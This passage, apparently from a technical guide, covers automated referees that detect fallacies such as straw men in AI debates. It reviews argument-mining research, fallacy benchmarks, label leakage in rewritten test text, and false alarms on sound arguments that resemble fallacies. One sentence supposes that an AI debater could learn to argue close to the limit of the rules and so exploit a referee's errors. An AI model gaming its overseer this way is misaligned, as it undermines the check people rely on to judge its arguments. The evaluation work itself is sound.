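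The tree's main limitation for a referee is that it covers one text at a time. If the second debater says "We should reject the plan because a ban on cars would hurt shops", the root is "because", with the rejection on one side and the harm to shops on the other. The tree doesn't show that the plan was never a ban.

### Answering the questions before giving a verdict

*An Explainable Framework for Misinformation Identification via Critical Question Answering* (Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence, 2025) presents a pipeline built around the critical questions. One model classifies the argument's scheme, which determines the questions to ask. Another model then answers each question yes or no. If any answer counts against the argument, the system marks it as potential misinformation and shows the user which question the argument failed.

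In one example, someone argues that gun owners should have to pass a background check and receive training, much as drivers need a licence. The system classifies this as an argument from analogy and checks whether differences between the two cases weaken the comparison. It finds that they do, so the argument fails. This rule is strict, because any two cases differ in some way, and many readers would think this comparison good enough for its purpose. A referee that accused a debater whenever an argument failed one such check would probably accuse many who argued fairly.

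To get training data, Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence had a language model write 4,000 textbook-style arguments, for and against 100 topics in each of 20 schemes. Experts kept 3,566 of them and answered 4,687 critical questions about roughly half of those. The answers cover ten schemes, but not expert opinion or slippery slope, so a model trained on them would have no training examples for the questions in either example above. The experts also found the questions hard. Their kappa was only 0.42 on a sample used to check agreement.

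RoBERTa, an encoder from 2019, identified the schemes of the textbook arguments almost perfectly, with a macro F1 of 0.99, but scored only 0.01 on real arguments from the BBC's *Question Time*. Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence raised the second score to 0.45 by merging the 20 schemes into eight groups and training the model further on some of the real dialogue. The scores differ because people leave so much out when they talk. A textbook argument from waste includes which past efforts would be wasted and why that matters. In the *Question Time* example, a speaker says only that we must embed our successes and that there is more work to do.

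The models also made many mistakes on the critical questions. A trained RoBERTa had a macro F1 of 0.71, or 0.74 when also given the evidence the experts had collected. GPT-4 scored 0.64 without that evidence and 0.63 with it. When the right answer was no, GPT-4 answered yes 53% of the time. This bias does not always favour the argument, since a yes to the question about differences between two cases counts against it. Both models are now old, and a current one might do much better.

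Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence scored the two stages separately and gave no accuracy for the final verdict. Mistakes at each stage can add up quickly. Suppose a system names the right scheme 80% of the time and answers each of three questions correctly 75% of the time. If the errors are independent, it gets all four right in 34% of cases (0.8 × 0.75³), although some wrong answers would not change the verdict.

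The pipeline does have an advantage over asking a model to write its own questions. *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (2025) reports that earlier researchers found such questions were often too generic, introduced ideas that were not in the text, relied on bad reasoning or only tested reading comprehension. A fixed list avoids most of these problems and gives an accused debater something specific to answer.

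### Finding arguments in unfamiliar text

A system has to recognise that a sentence is part of an argument before it can name the argument's scheme. Feger, Boland and Dietze (2025), in *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining*, tested four encoders on 17 datasets. The best macro F1 on each dataset averaged 0.79 when the encoders were trained and tested on the same dataset. When they were trained on one dataset and tested on another, 97% of the results were below that average and 62% were below 0.65.

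The encoders seem to have relied on the topic. Feger and colleagues deleted punctuation and function words, including "because" and "therefore", which removed about half of each sentence. Three of the four encoders still did almost as well on other datasets as they had with the full sentences. The reported error rates imply that the four encoders together missed about 44% of arguments and wrongly marked about 26% of the other sentences as arguments.

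Touché's *Generalizability of Argument Identification in Context 2026* (2026) ran a competition on the same problem. Teams could train on ten existing datasets, but the official ranking used 340 items from a Twitter dataset not among the ten. Each item had three labels, one under its original guidelines and two under guidelines from other datasets, because researchers disagree about what an argument is. Teams also received the source documents and, where available, the guidelines. The table gives macro F1 for five of the eight entries, as published in May 2026.

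| System | New dataset | Ten familiar datasets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with extracted context | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Gemma 2 27B with refined prompts | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Hybrid that picks a method for each dataset | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 0.59 | 0.81 |

The fine-tuned Mistral 7B ranked first of eight entries on the familiar datasets and last on the new one. A builder who tested it only on familiar data would have chosen the wrong system for debates on new topics. Prompting a larger model worked better on the new dataset but was not reliable everywhere. GPT-5.2 scored 0.48 on company earnings calls, about the same as guessing, and 0.70 on US presidential debates, which are closer to the work a referee would do.

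In *Justification of Emotional Appeal in Computational Argumentation* (2026), which draws partly on British parliamentary debates, DeepSeek-V3.2 identified arguments with a macro F1 of 0.81 but scored 0.59 at extracting the exact passages that gave their context. A referee needs to do both, because the context may be what the other side distorted.

### How early mistakes spread

Linking statements to one another is harder still. Bhargava, Tonelli and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Structure Prediction in Online Conversations*, compared small trained models with prompted open models of 12 to 14 billion parameters on three sets of conversations. They found that the main difficulty was working out which statements support or attack which others, because speakers often leave the connection unstated. Distance may add to the difficulty, since about a quarter of the links in the Reddit discussions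 joined statements at least three sentences apart.

If a system misses a sentence or a link, every later step works from the wrong argument. Suppose it overlooks both of the first debater's reasons, congestion and Dr Lund's statement. The proposal to charge drivers then looks like a bare assertion, and a referee may wrongly flag him for offering no support. If the system keeps Lund's statement but links it to a claim about shops, the appeal to expertise seems to fail the question of whether the claim falls within the expert's field.

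Other mistakes make the referee miss real offences. Suppose a system shortens the proposal to "charge drivers to enter the centre", dropping the limit to weekday mornings. If the second debater then attacks a charge that applies day and night, her description matches the shortened version, and the referee lets the straw man pass. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (2026) reports that its system occasionally merged a premise with a conclusion and could not handle unstated conclusions, which debaters often rely on. Some errors in that evaluation were harmless. For example, the system joined two sentences that the answer key had split even though they meant the same thing.

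The choice of links also affects what a system can detect. Bhargava and colleagues started from annotations that include rephrasing as a relation, but kept only support and attack. With only those two links, the second debater's reply would appear simply as an attack on the morning fee. To find the straw man, the system also has to record that she offered "a ban" as a restatement of his proposal, so that a later step can check whether the restatement is accurate.

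### When parsing is worth the cost

Checking every possible link takes much more computation as a debate grows. The *Question Time* conversations that Bhargava and colleagues used for training contain about ten statements each, which makes 45 possible pairs, of which only about six are linked. A debate with 60 statements has 1,770 pairs. Splitting the work into stages may not improve results. On conversations from the same programme, systems that found the statements and links in one step were better at finding links than systems that found the statements first and then paired them. The two designs were about equally good at finding statements.

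For a short exchange, then, it probably makes sense to give a strong model both turns in full and ask whether the reply describes the proposal correctly. The full text contains all the words the model needs, and a parser could only lose some of them. None of these studies compared this approach with a parser on straw men, so anyone building a detector would have to test both on real debates.

Parsing is more useful when a debate is long and the original proposal is many turns back, or when someone has to check the referee's reasons. The referee doesn't need to parse the whole argument. It could extract only the position that the reply attributes to the opponent and the earlier passage that supposedly contains it, and quote both with each flag. It should also have the full transcript when it decides, because the parser may drop a qualification, such as "on weekday mornings", that could show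 whether the reply was fair.

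## Choosing a detector and reading its accuracy

Even if a builder parses the debate first, a model still has to decide whether an argument is fallacious. Researchers have tried four main kinds of detector, which differ in cost and in the mistakes they tend to make.

### Four kinds of detector

One option is to fine-tune a small encoder, such as RoBERTa, on labelled arguments and run it on new text. It returns a label without reasons. Running it takes little compute, but labelling the training data is slow. In *Socrates or Smartypants*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2025) estimate that screening, labelling and rewording 502 short Reddit posts takes one person about 63 hours. These models also tend to learn the wording of their training texts rather than the fallacy. Navyansh Singh (2026) reports a false-positive rate of 64% on Reddit texts for an encoder trained on CoCoLoFa.

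Builders can save labelling time by having a language model write extra training examples, but these don't always improve the detector. *MisSynth* (2025) reports that such examples raised the F1 of Llama 3.1 8B by more than 35 points on MISSCI, a benchmark about misrepresented science. Rodia, Schiau and colleagues found that adding paraphrases of Italian social media posts could make a detector worse, probably because some paraphrases no longer fit their labels.

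A large general-purpose model needs no further training. The builder gives it the argument and a list of fallacies and asks which one applies. This is called zero-shot prompting because the prompt contains no worked examples. The builder needs labeled arguments only for testing, but pays for at least one call to a large model per argument. Typical errors include overusing a broad label such as hasty generalization and giving an answer that is not on the list.

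The prompt can also include definitions, worked examples or the patterns that each fallacy tends to follow. This makes the prompt longer and usually requires some labelled examples. The model may then choose a pattern that fits the structure of an argument but not its content.

The most expensive option is to have several models argue the case as in a court. For the reply about a car ban, one model would argue that it misdescribes the morning fee, another would defend it as a fair prediction of where the fee will lead, and a third would decide. If each advocate speaks twice, this takes five calls per argument. *The Judge Effect in Two-Round Legal Debate on LegalBench* (Johnson, Bilgin and Licato, 2026) compared two advocates alone with two advocates and a judge on questions about contracts. Adding the judge improved accuracy in all three set-ups where one model played every part. This method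 has the same weakness as the debates it would supervise, since a persuasive accusing model may convince the judge of a flaw that isn't there.

### GPT-4 against trained classifiers in 2024

*Are LLMs Good Zero-Shot Fallacy Classifiers?* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares seven prompted models with versions of T5, an older language model, that were fine-tuned on fallacy data. The models are now long out of date, so the scores don't show how well current ones perform, but the comparison still helps in choosing between fine-tuning a model and prompting one.

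The table gives macro F1 for the best T5 model and GPT-4. "Several steps" means GPT-4 answered preparatory questions before it named the fallacy.

| Dataset | T5, fine-tuned | GPT-4, one prompt | GPT-4, several steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argotario | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| LOGIC | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Reddit comments | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| US presidential debates | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| News propaganda | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
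| MAFALDA (new to T5) | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| COVID-19 news and posts (new to T5) | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

T5 did better than GPT-4 on four of the five datasets T5 had trained on, but GPT-4 did better on the two it had not. On the presidential debates, T5 scored 0.62 when it trained on other examples from those debates, but a T5 of the same size scored only 0.33 when it trained on Argotario, LOGIC and the Reddit comments. A referee will face debates on topics its builder did not anticipate, so the lower score is a better guide to how well it will perform.

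Pan and colleagues tried several kinds of preparatory question. In the one with the best average rank across models and datasets, the model summarised or paraphrased the text, then judged whether it was reasonable, and finally named the fallacy. In the one with the worst, it extracted the premises and conclusion and checked whether the premises entail the conclusion. Pan and colleagues think this drew the model's attention away from the type of fallacy and towards entailment, which many arguments lack for reasons unrelated to their label.

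Extra prompting steps helped small models most. They added 7.5 points on average for Llama 3 8B but only 1.6 for GPT-4, and required two or three times as many calls. They also made some models less likely to choose an answer from the list of fallacies. When the model first gave a free analysis without a summary, about 15% of its final answers named a fallacy outside the list or called a fallacious text sound, compared with 4% for a single prompt with definitions. The GPT-4 scores slightly overstate the accuracy a builder can expect, because they come from whichever prompt did best on each dataset, and a builder has to choose the prompt before seeing the scores.

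GPT-4 mislabelled many different fallacies as hasty generalization. Its own definition of that fallacy included reaching a conclusion before having all the relevant facts, which would cover most of the others. It also mislabelled most of the COVID-19 examples as sound. Llama 3 8B overused false dilemma, personal attack and false authority.

### Definitions, examples and patterns

*Beyond Logical Forms* describes a way to give a model better guidance without fine-tuning it. It has three steps.

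1. Llama 3.3 70B reads each training example in LOGIC with its correct label and explains why the label fits.
2. For each type of fallacy, o4-mini reads the examples and explanations and writes general patterns. It keeps small connecting words and replaces the subject matter with placeholders.
3. The researchers keep the set of patterns that works best on separate validation examples, usually three to six for each type, and put them in the prompt.

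One red herring pattern describes a reply that moves from the original issue to an irrelevant topic. Some patterns are closer to logical forms, while others are mostly about wording. The method still needed some manual work because it missed certain fallacies, such as shifting the burden of proof, that LOGIC groups under a broader name. The researchers separated those examples and ran the extraction again.

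The experiments with six models cost $75 in total. The table gives the percentage of LOGIC's test examples that each model named correctly.

| Model | Names of fallacies only | With definitions | With patterns | With patterns, similar examples and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 61.7 | 62.1 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
| GPT-4o | 62.7 | 65.0 | 73.2 | 73.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 62.7 | 62.2 | 70.5 | 73.2 |
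| Gemma 3 27B | 60.5 | 63.5 | 68.5 | 70.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 57.8 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55.8 | 59.1 | 64.5 | 67.2 |

Definitions made little difference, perhaps because the models had already learned them. Patterns added 6 to 11 points. But when the prompt instead included the most similar training example for each type, o4-mini did almost as well, at 70.2%. Randomly chosen examples raised its score only to 63.6%. If a builder already has a good labelled set, looking up similar examples may be simpler than extracting patterns.

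The patterns were less useful on other data. On 105 Reddit comments, o4-mini's accuracy rose from 82.8% to 84.7%, a difference of two comments. On presidential debates, its accuracy fell from 67.3% to 65.5%, although macro F1 rose from 0.51 to 0.56. Emotional language made up 62.5% of the debate test set, so always giving that label would have been nearly as accurate. Similar examples worked much better on the debates, with an accuracy of 81.7% and a macro F1 of 0.70.

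Accuracy on LOGIC varied widely by type of fallacy, which the overall scores don't show. It was on average 22% lower for fallacies that depend on meaning and context than for those with a clearer structure. The fallacy of extension, the class closest to the straw man, was in the group with lower accuracy.

A model can lose a distortion when it summarises an argument. In one example, a teaching assistant proposes giving a few extra points to students who completed a difficult assignment, and the professor replies that giving everyone a perfect score would stop students working. The researchers had four models write out the form of the argument before naming the fallacy. o4-mini identified the exaggeration and correctly labelled the reply a straw man. Gemma 3 27B summarised the reply as an objection to giving extra points, which removed the distortion, and then labelled the argument a formal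 fallacy. GPT-4.1 mini kept the words "perfect score" but still labelled the reply a hasty generalization. A referee that summarises a debate before judging it could make either mistake.

More than one answer may also be reasonable. When o4-mini could list five patterns for each argument, its first choice was correct 66.7% of the time. The correct label was among its first two choices 75.1% of the time and among all five 88.5% of the time. A referee's list of alternatives would be more useful to a person checking flags than to an automatic penalty, which needs a single decision.

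Presidential debates are also difficult because a sentence may not make sense without the ones before it. *Overview of MM-ArgFallacy2025 on Multimodal Argumentative Fallacy Detection and Classification* (Mancini, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that addressed this problem. Teams received a sentence from a debate as text, audio or both. One task was to decide whether it contained a fallacy, and another was to name the broad category of a known fallacy. According to the University of Bologna's page for the competition, systems could use every earlier sentence in the debate and the matching audio. A referee for models that debate in writing has no tone of voice to analyse, but it does need the earlier sentences. The labels for these debates do not include the straw man, however, so a system could do well without comparing a reply with the statement it answers.

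### When longer reasoning makes detection worse

Many newer models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Xu and colleagues tested whether this helps them detect fallacies. Their benchmark, SmartyPat-Bench, contains 502 popular posts from a Reddit forum where people make deliberately silly arguments. One post asks why meteors always land in craters. Two of the researchers labelled each post with one or more of 14 fallacies.

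Three types made up almost 80% of the labels, and labelling by hand was slow, so the researchers also built a generator. It uses logical rules for 11 of the 14 types. The rule for the fallacy of composition, for example, requires a part that has some property and a whole that lacks it. A language model supplies possible facts, such as that a chimney survives a fire but its building does not. A logic program checks that the facts fit the rule, and a language model turns them into a sentence that wrongly concludes that the building survives too. The label is then known in advance, provided the model's facts are true.

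Xu and colleagues published the study at AAAI, an AI conference, in March 2026. Of the nine models they tested, reasoning models often did worse at detection because they flagged too many sound sentences, but generally did better at naming the type of fallacy. The researchers blame overanalysis. Everyday arguments leave a lot unsaid, so a model that looks for a flaw long enough can usually find something to criticise. When the argument is already known to be fallacious, the extra analysis helps the model tell similar types apart. *Beyond Logical Forms* also found that reasoning models were better at naming fallacies.

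A builder could therefore try using a short prompt to decide whether to flag a turn, and longer reasoning only to explain the flag. This would need testing on current models, because Xu and colleagues ran their experiments in 2025. The posts they used are also very different from a serious debate. Before testing, they reworded the questions as explicit inferences, so the one about meteors became a claim that craters cause meteors. This makes the mistake easier to see than in the original joke.

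### Sound arguments that resemble fallacies

For *Fallacy Detection 2026* (2026), Touché's organisers took their data from Reddit comments that Sahai and colleagues had labelled, and chose sound arguments whose reasoning resembles one of the task's eight fallacies. A legitimate appeal to authority might appear alongside a fallacious one, for example, so a detector has to find the error rather than the topic or the argumentation scheme. This avoids a common weakness of such tests, in which the sound arguments look so different from the fallacious ones that a detector can score well by flagging every mention of an expert or a tradition.

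Teams could use two versions of each comment. The base version adds relevant information from the thread's title and the comment it answers, so it can be understood on its own. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 produced the enhanced version by rewriting the base text, given whether the text was fallacious and, if so, which fallacy it contained.

The results on the base text are more useful to a referee. The published recall figures are consistent with a test set of 115 fallacies and 118 sound arguments, so the table shows them as counts. It includes seven of the entries that Touché lists, including two from the organisers.

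| Team and system | Fallacies found, of 115 | Sound arguments wrongly flagged, of 118 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| grtsh, llm-court-01 | 90 | 20 | 0.807 |
| UZHCL, st1-base | 73 | 15 | 0.751 |
| veritas, RoBERTa-large | 77 | 23 | 0.737 |
| helium, Gemma 4 31B | 75 | 21 | 0.736 |
| Webis (organisers), courtroom trial | 85 | 39 | 0.704 |
| ooooooo, base | 106 | 65 | 0.665 |
| Organisers' simple LLM baseline | 89 | 91 | 0.460 |

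The best system found 78% of the fallacies and correctly passed 83% of the sound arguments. Its name suggests that models argued the case as in a court. That approach does not guarantee a good result, since the Webis entry, which the Touché programme describes as adversarial advocacy with an appeal, wrongly flagged almost twice as many sound arguments as the best system did. RoBERTa-large, a small model, scored almost the same as the much larger Gemma 4 31B.

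Small differences in rank mean little with only 233 arguments. By a standard statistical approximation, an accuracy near 0.81 has a margin of error of about 5 points either way, and the systems in second to eighth place were all within 4 points of each other. The winner's lead is clearer but still small, at 12 fewer mistakes than UZHCL (45 versus 57).

Precision would be much lower in a debate where fallacies were rare. If only 5 turns in 100 were fallacious and the winner's error rates stayed the same, about one flag in five would be correct. Precision might be higher in practice, because Touché's sound arguments are deliberately confusing and many ordinary turns would be easier to recognize as sound. But an AI debater that learned to argue close to the limit of the rules would produce more sound arguments that are easily mistaken for fallacies.

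On the classification task, the best system using base text had a macro F1 of 0.859 and named 99 of the 115 fallacies correctly. UZHCL submitted it, and the title of the team's paper refers to fine-tuned encoders and synthetic training data. The system recognised every appeal to authority but missed 5 of the 16 appeals to tradition, and about a third of the arguments it labelled as false dilemmas were something else. The better court-style entry from grtsh scored 0.671, partly because it gave no valid answer for 25 fallacies, which Touché counted as errors. Its detector had missed the same number of fallacies, so the system may have left blank the arguments it had labelled as sound. It classified 79% of the other 90 correctly.

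The classification score covers only fallacies that have already been found. If the best detector were followed by the best classifier, and their errors were independent, the combined system would find and correctly name about 67% of the fallacies (0.783 × 0.861).

### What the rewritten text gave away

Scores on the enhanced text were much higher. The best system reached a macro F1 of 0.957 for detection, with 10 mistakes. The table compares entries from teams that used both versions. It also includes a word-count classifier that the team sevitha ran on the enhanced text.

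| Team and system | Base text | Enhanced text |
|---|---|---|
| UZHCL | 0.751 | 0.944 |
| veritas, RoBERTa-large | 0.737 | 0.927 |
| NapierNLP, CVB | 0.734 | 0.910 |
| Webis, courtroom trial | 0.704 | 0.841 |
| Organisers' simple LLM baseline | 0.460 | 0.438 |
| sevitha, word counts | not entered | 0.884 |

Touché's example of a hasty generalization shows how the text changed. A Reddit user complains about two unreliable Hondas and concludes that the whole brand is overrated. In the base version, the user says "Every Honda I've ever been around has been a headache". In the enhanced version, the user claims that "there isn't one reliable model in the whole lineup", that two cars are all the proof anyone needs, and that their own experience settles the matter. The original argument was already weak, but its weakness is explicit in the enhanced version, which also attributes a more extreme position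 to the user. A debater who restated an opponent's argument this way to attack it would be using a straw man.

Touché required the rewritten comments to sound natural and keep their original tone and stance, but a model given the right answer can still word fallacious and sound arguments differently. This is a form of label leakage, where the test text contains information about the answer that would not be available in real use. A referee could not get a debate turn rewritten this way, because someone would first have to decide whether it was fallacious.

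The word-count classifier's results are strong evidence that the leak is in the vocabulary. The classifier counts the words in each comment, gives more weight to words that are rare in other comments, and adds up the evidence for each label. It ignores word order, so it can't use the structure of an argument. Yet it scored 0.884 on the enhanced text, while the best system of any kind scored 0.807 on the base text. Word counts were also enough to name the fallacies, with a macro F1 of 0.954. In the combined ranking for both kinds of text, another word-count system ranked twelfth for detection, one place above llm-court-01.

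Leaked vocabulary may not explain the whole increase. The rewriting also made the fallacies more blatant, which could help a detector that does follow the reasoning. The Webis courtroom appears to rely on prompting rather than training on these comments, so it had less chance to learn the rewriting model's habits, but it still gained 14 points, compared with 19 for the fine-tuned RoBERTa. The organisers' baseline did not benefit. It wrongly flagged 77% of the sound arguments in the base version and 87% in the enhanced one. Training a detector on the enhanced text and testing it on the base text would help separate the explanations, because learned habits of wording should be less useful there. Running the word-count classifier on the base text would also help, by showing how well the comments' vocabulary predicted the labels before the rewriting.

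Touché's organisers openly describe how the enhanced text was made, and they rank the two versions separately as well as together. The same problem is easier to miss when a builder creates a dataset from scratch. Because few labelled straw men exist, a builder might ask a language model to write a fair reply and a distorted one to each of a thousand proposals. If the distorted replies contain more words like "ban" and "every", a detector can learn those words without using the proposal. The builder can check for this by running a simple word-count classifier on the replies alone. If it scores well above chance, the detector may not need to compare each reply with its proposal, the comparison that defines a straw man.

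### A checklist for reading a published score

Two scores with the same name can measure very different abilities. These questions help a reader decide what a score means for a referee.

- Which text did the detector read? Look for the original words and enough of the earlier debate to understand them. If someone rewrote the text, find out whether they knew the labels. Even Touché's base text is tidier than a real comment.
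- Which sound arguments were in the test? If there were none, as in LOGIC, the score measures only classification. If there were some, check whether they resemble fallacies and how many the detector wrongly flagged. Princeton CITP's *Facts & Fictions* (2026) tested AI systems that play Supreme Court justices so that lawyers can practise, and reports that most models detected over 80% of fallacies in seven of ten categories. A detection rate measures recall, not false alarms.
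- Which classes did the test include? Touché's eight do not include the straw man. Names can also mislead. SmartyPat-Bench includes "contextomy", or quoting out of context, but one of its examples takes the saying "time is money" literally, which is very different from misquoting an opponent. If one class makes up most of the test, compare the score with that of a model that always gives that answer.
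- Which answers did the researchers count? Lim and Perrault (2024) report an accuracy of 0.79 for GPT-4 at identifying fallacies, which rises to 0.90 when they leave out invalid and unidentified cases. A referee has to do something with those cases too.
- Which measure did they use? On Touché's base text, the ooooooo system in the table had an F1 of 0.741 on fallacies alone, higher than the 0.719 of UZHCL's system. But it wrongly flagged 55% of the sound arguments, compared with 13% for UZHCL. Macro F1 puts UZHCL well ahead.
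- Which model did they test, and when? The publication date is not enough, since the SmartyPat paper appeared in 2026 with results from 2025. Look for the exact version of the model and the prompt. Also check when the test answers became public. Touché released its answers on 13 June 2026, so a model trained after that date may have seen them.

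## Testing for false alarms on sound arguments

A detector's false-positive rate depends on which sound arguments are in the test. Dr Lund's statement about the morning charge is a reasonable appeal to expert opinion if Lund studies road charging, but it closely resembles a fallacious appeal to a famous actor. It is a matched negative, a sound argument that uses the same scheme as a fallacy without committing it. The remark "I have cycled in this city for years" also contains no fallacy, but a detector can correctly leave it unflagged without assessing any reasoning.

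The overall false-positive rate depends on the mix of easy items and matched negatives. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 5% of the easy items and 60% of the matched negatives. If matched negatives make up 2% of the sound class, the overall rate is 0.98 × 5% + 0.02 × 60%, or about 6%. In a debate where 40% of the sound turns cite an expert, generalise from a sample or predict a chain of consequences, the same detector would wrongly flag 27% of the sound turns.

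### Fourteen hand-built arguments

Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence (2023), in *Detecting Argumentative Fallacies in the Wild*, wrote two short arguments, one sound and one fallacious, for each of seven argumentation schemes. The sound argument satisfies all the scheme's critical questions, and the fallacious one fails at least one. In the sound appeal to expert opinion, a professor of virology says that sneezing can spread viruses. In the fallacious one, Stephen Hawking, presented as an expert on AI, says that AI could end the human race. In the sound slippery slope, a student's night out could lead to a failed exam, lower grades and no place at a good college. In the fallacious one, lowering the drinking age from 21 to 18 would end with ten-year-olds drunk in bars.

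They gave these arguments to GPT-4 and to a RoBERTa model that they had fine-tuned on Reddit comments and US presidential debates. Each model classified the arguments in two ways, once by choosing among four named fallacies and "none", and once by choosing between "fallacy" and "none". A model tells a pair apart if it flags the fallacy and labels the sound argument "none".

| Model and choice of answers | Fallacies found, of 7 | Sound arguments wrongly flagged, of 7 | Pairs told apart, of 7 |
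|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, named fallacies or "none" | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| RoBERTa, "fallacy" or "none" | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| GPT-4, named fallacies or "none" | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| GPT-4, "fallacy" or "none" | 7 | 2 | 5 |

On ordinary test data, RoBERTa had scored far better than GPT-4 at deciding whether an argument was fallacious, with a macro F1 of 0.80 against 0.51. On the fourteen arguments, it flagged eleven as fallacious and distinguished between the two arguments in only one pair. Its training data may partly explain this. All 402 examples from the presidential debates were fallacious and all 1,650 sound examples came from Reddit, so the model could score well partly by telling political speech from forum comments.

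GPT-4 did much better when it did not have to name the fallacy. When given the list of names, it labelled a sound argument about agreement among climate scientists as an appeal to authority, although the argument was from popular opinion. Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence attribute this to the word "scientists".

Fourteen arguments are enough to show that a problem exists, but too few to measure how common it is. If a detector flags 2 of 7 sound arguments, its true false-positive rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 64%. Some of the labels are also debatable. One supposedly sound argument rejects a salesman's case for petrol cars because he drives an electric one. GPT-4 flagged it as a personal attack, and many readers would agree, since petrol cars might be more reliable whatever he drives. Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence built their pipeline of critical questions in 2025 in response to failures like these.

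### What the sound classes contain

Singh and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks can't reveal this weakness because of how researchers collect the sound examples. Yeh, Wan and Huang (2024) collected the 3,130 comments in CoCoLoFa's sound class by asking crowd workers to write without fallacious logic, but they did not ask for sound arguments that resemble fallacies. In other datasets, the sound class is mostly text that annotators did not mark as fallacious.

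Singh and colleagues had two volunteers sort 183 items from four datasets to find out what these classes contain. The volunteers did not know how any detector had classified the items. They looked for matched negatives for the eight fallacy types in CoCoLoFa, which include appeal to authority and slippery slope.

| Dataset | Items sampled | Matched negatives | Other arguments | Not arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
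| CoCoLoFa | 30 | 1 | 28 | 1 |
| Reddit comments | 30 | 1 | 17 | 12 |
| MAFALDA | 63 | 1 | 29 | 33 |
| Argotario | 60 | 0 | 21 | 39 |

Only 3 of the 183 items were matched negatives. The volunteers agreed on 86% of the items overall, but much less often about which ones were matched negatives, so the exact count is uncertain. Even when Singh and colleagues searched for matched negatives deliberately, picking 25 promising candidates from the same kind of material, the volunteers confirmed only 10.

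Some matched negatives in CoCoLoFa may be mislabeled as fallacies. Two experts reviewed 237 of its comments for Yeh and colleagues and found 12 that were "fallacy-like" but valid. Workers assigned to write a fallacy had instead written a sound argument with the same scheme. If those comments kept their assigned labels, a model trained on CoCoLoFa learned to classify them as fallacies.

Results on CoCoLoFa's test set also hint at the problem. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned ModernBERT, a recent encoder, to sort comments into the eight fallacies and "none". When it misclassified a fallacious comment, it answered "none" 77% of the time and named the wrong fallacy the other 23%. It was better at telling the fallacies from one another than from sound comments. The human experts in the CoCoLoFa study had the same difficulty, disagreeing mostly about whether a comment was fallacious and less often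 about the type.

### How Singh and colleagues built Scheme Foils

Because natural examples were so scarce, Singh and colleagues generated their own and released them as a dataset called Scheme Foils. They took fallacious comments from existing datasets and had Gemini 2.5 Flash write two new arguments for each: a matched negative, and a control argument that covers the same topic with a similar length and tone but uses a different scheme.

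For example, suppose the original comment says that a morning charge would speed up the buses because a famous actor says so.

- The matched negative could say that Dr Lund, who studies road charging, expects the charge to speed up the buses, so it probably would.
- The control could say that buses ran faster on the 200 weekdays with the least traffic, so a charge that reduces traffic would probably help. This is a generalisation from a sample, and the sample is large enough to support it.

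The generator wrote each argument from scratch. If it had only replaced the actor with Lund, most of the original wording would have remained, and a detector might have flagged the new version for its wording rather than its scheme. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, then checked the results and rejected 128 of the matched negatives based on CoCoLoFa, nearly all because they no longer followed the scheme, and 58 of the controls. That left 655 matched negatives and 738 controls. Scheme Foils also includes 387 matched negatives and 389 controls based on Reddit comments.

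The control helps to separate two explanations for a false alarm. If a detector just tends to flag polished, machine-written arguments, it should flag both kinds, but nothing would lead it to label the argument about 200 weekdays an appeal to authority. If it recognises schemes, it should label the Lund argument an appeal to authority and the control a hasty generalization. Singh and colleagues therefore compare how often each kind receives the label of the original fallacy.

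### What the detectors flagged

ModernBERT wrongly flagged 16.6% of CoCoLoFa's ordinary sound class and 58.9% of the matched negatives. In August 2026, Singh and colleagues ran the same test on three general-purpose models that had not been trained on the dataset, giving them a list of the eight fallacies plus "none". The last column gives the percentage-point difference between how often matched negatives and controls received the original fallacy's label.

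| Detector | Ordinary sound class flagged | Matched negatives flagged | Controls flagged | Difference in original label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, fine-tuned | 16.6% | 58.9% | 93.5% | 40.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.9% | 66.6% | 90.4% | 45.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.1% | 37.6% | 74.1% | 31.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.5% | 33.0% | not reported | 25.5 |

ModernBERT gave 85.9% of the controls the label matching their own scheme, and only 0.4% the label of the original fallacy. It recognised schemes very well but labelled many sound uses of them as fallacies. The three general-purpose models showed the same pattern, though it was weaker in Sonnet 5 than in Haiku 4.5.

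Singh and colleagues also trained ModernBERT on Reddit comments and tested it on Reddit material. It still flagged 62.0% of the matched negatives, compared with 5.7% of the ordinary sound class, so a mismatch between training and test text was not the only cause of the false alarms.

They also tried the detector on sound arguments written by people. The items the volunteers had sorted, including the hand-picked candidates, contained 13 confirmed matched negatives. The CoCoLoFa detector flagged 7 of them (54%), compared with 21 of 110 other arguments (19%) and 5 of 85 items that were not arguments (6%). The rate for the matched negatives could plausibly be from 29% to 77%, but it is higher than the other two rates, which is consistent with the experiment on generated text.

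The sound arguments that Touché selected for its 2026 competition are a harder test than ordinary sound comments but an easier one than Scheme Foils. The CoCoLoFa detector flagged 16.3% of ordinary sound Reddit comments, 26.2% of Touché's sound arguments and 42.9% of Scheme Foils' matched negatives based on Reddit. Singh and colleagues conclude that choosing arguments that resemble a fallacy is a weaker test than writing arguments that answer the scheme's critical question. But when the detector flagged a Touché argument, it named the fallacy the argument was meant to resemble only about 15% of the time, so scheme recognition explains few of those false alarms.

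Rewriting the Touché arguments with knowledge of their labels raised the detector's false-positive rate to 36.6%. According to Touché's guidelines, the rewriting was meant to make features of each argument's scheme clearly identifiable, in sound arguments as well as fallacious ones. The increase is consistent with the detector reacting to schemes, but Singh and colleagues set the result aside because the rewriting depended on the labels.

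### Why the gap reversed under a yes-or-no prompt

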